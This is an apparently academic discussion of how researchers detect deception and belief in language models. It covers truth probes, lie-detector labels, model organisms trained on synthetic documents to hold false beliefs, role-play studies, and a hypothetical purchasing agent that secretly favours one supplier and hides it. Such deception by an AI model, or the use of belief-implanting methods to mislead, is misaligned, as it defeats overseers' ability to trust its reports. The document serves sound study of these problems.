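They tested that label by telling the model it could stop role-playing and then asking it about itself. The model almost always returned to its original identity after a MASK scenario, and it also did so after the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen". But when the instructions had simply stated that it was Qwen, it kept giving that identity until the researchers presented convincing evidence or used prompts resembling jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's rules. They conclude that the plain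 statement had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of prompt work differently, but there is another explanation for the difference. Companies often give a chatbot a new name, so a model might learn to use whatever name its instructions contain without treating this as a role. An invitation to stop role-playing would then have no effect, whatever the model believed. We still don't know which label is right, and a detector trained on thousands of such examples would learn whichever one the researchers chose.

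### Five workarounds

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider five ways round these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete.

Researchers could look for known falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing the opposite. These are easier to produce than strategic deception because the model needs no plan. But labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes, and it is unclear whether statements made while playing a role should count. A detector of known falsehoods would also miss deception that uses only true statements. For example, the purchasing agent could report A's low unit price accurately and leave out the delivery charge.

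Labels could also come from a model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt about the label, but a model may also deceive the user without writing anything of the kind. Because every labelled lie would come with text about lying, a detector could score well by recognising that text. It might then fail on a more capable model that could plan a deception without writing it down.

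Researchers can also train model organisms. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of lying shapes what a model does, so it may produce only a conditioned response. Researchers can instead try to give the model a false belief and train it to deny holding that belief. They then have to check that the model really holds the belief, and they have less evidence the better the model hides it.

One advantage of studying deception in real use is that agents act as well as talk. An agent that praises one supplier but orders from another provides better evidence than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But real cases have more possible explanations than laboratory ones. In 2025, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda also thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

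The last workaround is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic deception. It might, but nobody could tell without confirmed cases of strategic deception, and a company would be reluctant to stop using a profitable agent because of an untested alarm.

For future work, they propose testing lie detectors in games that reward lying, which may be a better idea. Two equally good players should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful. Luck alone would produce at least 60 wins in 100 games only about 3% of the time, for example. Nobody has to decide which statements were lies, so the test avoids premise 3. But a detector could help a player win without recognising lies. In Werewolf, it might just detect who the werewolf is, so researchers would have to try the same detector in different games.

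### The labels researchers choose

Even accurate labels reflect the concepts of the people who chose them. Linear probes worked well on the Othello network once researchers labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, though both sets of labels were correct. Friedman and Duede suspect that the label "true" has similar alternatives, such as "reasonable", "common knowledge" and "widely believed by experts". "Paris is in France" fits all four descriptions, so a probe trained on such sentences could have learned to detect any of them.

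The same problem arises when researchers find features first and name them afterwards. Chalmers discusses a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic used to break down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit, named after the Golden Gate Bridge, also responded to other bridges. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic. We can't tell from the label "sycophancy" whether the model has the goal of flattering someone or is just flattering them. People can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept.

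In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that the tools for looking inside a model do not reveal content. They imagine researchers studying a program that identifies animals in photographs. The researchers work out which image would activate a certain neuron most strongly, see that it looks like a dog's snout, and conclude that the program recognises dogs partly by their snouts. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the word "snout" themselves. Cappelen and Dever make the same point about brains. If a pattern of neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, it would not follow that you were thinking about Argentina.

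This is a good objection to naming a feature by looking at a picture, but it is less effective against an intervention. If switching off the neuron made the program miss dogs whose snouts were visible but not dogs seen from behind, the evidence would come from how the program used the neuron. Someone would still have to describe the result in words, but that is true of any experiment. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings from inside a model can support conclusions about its thoughts when combined with further philosophical argument.

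### Belief or acceptance

Suppose a probe correctly shows that the purchasing agent represents *A will deliver within two weeks* as true, and the agent uses this representation to plan its orders. Friedman and Duede point out that the representation still may not be a belief. The philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes belief from acceptance. To accept something is to treat it as a good enough basis for action, whether or not one believes it. A manager who expects delivery in one week may plan for two, because running out of paper would be expensive.

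Acceptance can look very much like belief, because it also guides action, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what people accept also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that probing can't distinguish the two, and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many contexts.

The distinction suggests a simple experiment:

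| Change | If the agent believes in two-week delivery | If it only accepts this for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of paper becomes harmless, with no new evidence about delivery | It still expects delivery to take two weeks | It may plan for one week |
| New evidence shows that A delivers in one week, with the stakes unchanged | It expects delivery in one week | It may still plan for two, to be safe |

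This answers part of the argument. A probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance in a single context, but a researcher can record its output in all four combinations of evidence and stakes. So telling the two apart requires varied contexts, but the measurements in each context can be internal. The researcher still needs to know that the agent understood the new stakes, and will normally judge this from what it says and does. Williams and colleagues add that studies of internal mechanisms already depend on behaviour, because researchers usually intervene on part of a model and see how its output changes.

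Friedman and Duede also mention that beliefs may be fragmented, so that a person can believe one thing in one context and something else in another. If the purchasing agent were like this, a probe whose results changed with the context might be reading a real belief each time. Experiments of this kind would not settle whether to call this several beliefs or no stable belief. Either way, the company needs to test the agent in the contexts where it will work.

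### Facts outside the network

Some relevant facts may lie outside the model. Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker who usually builds sentences using shortcuts, such as reusing remembered sentences with a few words changed. Another part of the speaker's brain contains the full rules of grammar and occasionally checks the results, which improves the shortcuts. Someone who recorded the brain during speech would find only the shortcuts. Yet Cappelen and Dever hold that the speaker is following the rules, because the rules shaped the shortcuts and determine what counts as a mistake. The checking could also happen outside the speaker's head, for example if other people corrected the mistakes.

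Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that a chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack, without any internal feature for them. Each move could result from a separate search through possible positions. Deception could work the same way, and then a detector might have no consistent feature to find, even if all its labels were correct.

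These examples show that failing to find a state inside a system doesn't prove that the system lacks it, but the search can still be useful. If the purchasing agent compares prices by shortcuts that usually agree with the company's accounts, the company would want to know where the shortcuts will go wrong. The method that Cappelen and Dever prefer is open to the same charge. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands questions, and infer the other mental states that normally go with them. This doesn't much help an auditor who suspects that the agent's ordinary behaviour is a pretence.

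A more general reason why activations may not be enough to determine what a system believes is externalism, the view that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's surroundings. In the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example, Twin Earth is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. A person on Earth and their double on Twin Earth both say "water", but they are talking about different substances, and many philosophers conclude that their beliefs differ too. Similarly, two companies could run identical copies of a purchasing agent and receive identically worded quotations from two different firms, both called A. The activations would be the same in both copies, but their beliefs would be about different firms.

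Chalmers suggests three ways to deal with externalism. Researchers can include facts about the environment when they interpret a model. They can restrict themselves to narrow content, the part of a belief's content that depends only on internal states. Or they can use facts about the environment where they know them and a description where they don't, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". The company can easily find out which firm sent a quotation without knowing anything about the agent's beliefs, so externalism makes internal evidence incomplete but not circular.

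### Labels from the world

The most direct reply to the charge of circularity is to take labels from the world. The rules of Othello determine which discs are on the board, so researchers can label its squares without interpreting anything the network does. Chalmers describes similar work with stories about tiny fictional worlds, where the key is in the chest or Greg lives in Italy. Researchers know what is true in each story and can check whether a probe recovers it from the activations.

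This breaks the circle of validation for the information condition, because it shows that the activations carry information about the board or the story, regardless of the model's answers. It doesn't break the circle for belief, because truth and belief can differ. Suppose a model is wrong about 5% of the statements in a test. A perfect detector of its beliefs would agree with only 95% of the labels, while a program that looked up the facts without using the model would agree with all of them. To treat true statements as things the model believes, researchers have to assume that it knows the facts, which is the principle of charity again. The assumption is reasonable for "Paris is in France" and much less so for a price that the agent may have misread.

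Labels from the world are also hard to get outside artificial settings, and they don't exist for goals.

### Predictions made in advance

Researchers can test a claim about an internal state without labelled examples by intervening on the state. They say what they think it represents, predict what should happen if they change it, and then change it. Writing the prediction down first stops them from explaining away a failure by revising what the agent supposedly wanted, as someone interpreting behaviour can.

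Predictions are most informative when they could easily fail. After Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave related answers, such as advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome should also be able to name it when asked about a tower there. According to Chalmers, such a model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Testing this second prediction showed that the edit changed the model's answers when the prompt named the tower, but not when the model had to supply the name.

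Interventions still require some assumptions. For example, strengthening an agent's belief that supplier B is cheaper should make it choose B only if it wants the cheapest supplier. But researchers can change internal states one at a time, leaving the rest alone, which an observer of ordinary choices can't do. If the results match the predictions for several different changes, few combinations of belief and desire will fit all the results.

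### Implanted beliefs

Model organisms offer labels from another source, the model's training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs and measured how deep the beliefs went. They used 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of events after the model's training data ended, some contradicted earlier events, and others were subtle technical errors. The least plausible were egregious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

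They compared three methods of implanting a fact:

- Prompting: they gave the model the most convincing of twenty sets of instructions written for the purpose.
- Direct editing: they altered the weights that seemed to store the fact.
- Synthetic documents: they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

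One implanted fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model applied this fact in related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They tested whether it kept the belief when challenged by telling it that someone had just trained it on something false, and by having another model argue with it over four turns. They also used truth probes to see whether the model represented the implanted fact the same way as real knowledge.

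Direct editing did badly throughout. Prompted models used the false facts in their work but often gave them up under criticism. Models trained on documents usually kept them, except for the egregiously false ones. Yet after both prompting and document training, ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted statements as true and the original facts as false. A researcher with only the probe would therefore have credited the prompted models with beliefs that they often abandoned when told to reconsider.

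Slocum and colleagues then made the internal test harder. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained probes on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on the one left out. The probes classified most of the false facts as false, even after document training. But they missed all the false facts about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, so for these facts they did not distinguish an implanted belief from ordinary knowledge.

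A difference doesn't prove disbelief either. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on how normal a statement seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have detected a trace of the documents' style.

In the gravity example, a model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If beliefs can be fragmented, the model believed the law while calculating but not while criticising, whereas on a stricter view it never believed the law at all. The researchers knew exactly what they had trained the model on, but that didn't settle whether it believed the law.

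Smith, Chughtai and Nanda use this study to argue that model organisms do not escape the circle of validation, because researchers have to check an implanted belief by the same means as any other. That is correct, but the label for an implanted belief has more support than usual. If a model has been trained on 40,000 documents saying that cakes bake at 450°F, we have a reason to expect the belief before we ask it anything. When it then designs an oven around that temperature and defends it in an argument, the training and the behaviour support the same label. Implanting beliefs works well for plausible facts. A company could use it to test whether a detector recognises a false belief about prices, though the result might not apply to a preference, which Slocum and colleagues did not try to implant.

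### Agreement between methods

If no source of labels is perfect, researchers can check whether methods with different weaknesses agree. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared a truth probe with two tests of behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical characters such as Charles Darwin, and examined false statements that the characters would have believed, for instance that an invisible "ether" carries light waves. In one behavioural test, they presented such a statement as the model's own and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree". In the other, they checked whether the model used the statement in later reasoning.

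For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on bad medical advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly on many other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The probe results for this model are for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. The figures for behaviour cover false statements on a wider range of subjects:

| Training | Rise in truth-probe score | Defended the statement | Reasoned from it |
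|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training, including self-description | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

On the probe's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The first model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but the probe's score barely changed and the model usually backed down. Both kinds of evidence suggest that it was mostly playing a part. They are less consistent for the other models. Longer character training made the model as stubborn as bad medical advice did, but raised the probe's score less than half as much.

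Individual statements allow a more direct comparison. The models playing historical characters were more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters. The chance of a defence rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above it. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that probes and behaviour can each mislead on their own but are more informative together. They also acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement sounds. The agreement would then be weaker evidence, because a statement that sounds likely might also be easier for a model to defend.

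Their study also shows why probes need calibration, which means checking an instrument on known cases and adjusting its scale. They trained their probe on plain sentences but needed to use it on conversations. There it still separated true from false statements well at one late layer of Llama, with an AUROC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at some earlier layers. Even at the late layer, the scores had shifted up or down as a whole, so Sturgeon and colleagues compared differences between scores instead of relying on a single score. If the company calibrated a probe on price lists and then used it on emails, it would have to check for the same problem.

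Agreement is worth much more when two methods have different ways of going wrong. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the purchasing agent secretly favours A. Each of two tests raises an alarm for 80% of agents that have such a preference and for 10% of agents that don't. After one alarm, the probability of a secret preference is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47%

If the second test also raises an alarm, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the probability rises to about 88%. If both tests were trained on the same faulty labels and always make the same mistakes, the probability stays at 47%. A truth probe and a lie detector trained on the same role-play examples might share nearly all their mistakes. A probe trained on facts about the world and an intervention whose effect someone predicted beforehand have fewer sources of error in common.

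The error rates in this calculation must come from labelled cases, so agreement loosens both the circle of evidence and the circle of validation without removing either. Methods that read internal states therefore mostly move the circle rather than escape it. This is still progress, because the remaining assumptions are more specific. "The agent can read a price list" and "the probe works on emails" are much easier to check than "the agent is sincere". These methods do not supply the definition of belief in nonintentional terms that Chisholm asked for, but the company can test its agent without one.

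Some questions may have no answer, even if many methods agree. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda give the example of someone who has left a keycard at home. They may believe that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket, or somewhere in the house, and there may be no fact about which of these they believe exactly. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises the concern that a log of an AI system's thoughts would be full of such choices. These choices matter only if the possible entries differ on something important. The company doesn't need to know whether the agent believes that A is "cheapest" or "the lowest bidder" if both lead to the same purchases, but it does need to know whether the agent "believes A is cheapest" or "believes B is cheaper and is hiding it".

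### Testing the purchasing agent

The company wants to know whether its agent honestly believes that A is the cheapest, believes that B is cheaper but wants A to win, or has no stable belief about the prices. It could set up test purchases in which it knows both prices and B is clearly cheaper, then compare the results with these predictions:

| What the company does | Honest agent | Agent that secretly favours A | Agent with no stable belief |
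|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a recommendation | Names B | Names A | Depends on details such as the order of the quotations |
| Applies a truth probe to "A is the cheapest" | Low score | Low score | Middling score, or one that changes with the wording |
| Swaps the names on the two quotations | Names A, and the probe's score rises | Names A, and the probe's score rises | No reliable change |
| Makes the order ten times larger at the same prices | No change | Same probe score, but it may give up A if the risk is too great | Either may change |
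| Reverses its internal representation of which price is lower | Switches to A | Still names A | No predictable effect |
| Weakens the internal state suspected of being a preference for A | Still names B | Switches to B | No predictable effect |

The clearest sign of a secret preference is that the probe's reading changes with the prices while the recommendation changes with the name. The last row matters most when an agent's choices alone could be explained by either a fair view of the prices or a strong liking for A, because the intervention changes the agent's liking without changing its beliefs.

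Before running these tests, the company should write down its predictions and find out how often its methods fail. It could train one copy of the agent on documents claiming that A is cheap, and another to favour A and deny doing so, much as Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. The probe should score "A is the cheapest" high in the first copy and low in the second. If it can't distinguish the two, a reassuring result from the real agent would mean little. The company should also test the probe on negated statements and on emails in which someone else claims that A is cheapest.

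A harder case is an agent that believes A is the cheapest because it favours A. It might overlook the delivery charges in A's quotation, for example. It would then sincerely recommend A even though B was cheaper, and the probe would give "A is the cheapest" a high score. Swapping the names would reveal the bias, because the agent would now misread the other quotation in A's favour and the probe's score would stay high. If the agent were lying, the score would be low before the swap and high afterwards. The company would have reason to correct both the biased agent and the lying one, though only the lying one was dishonest.
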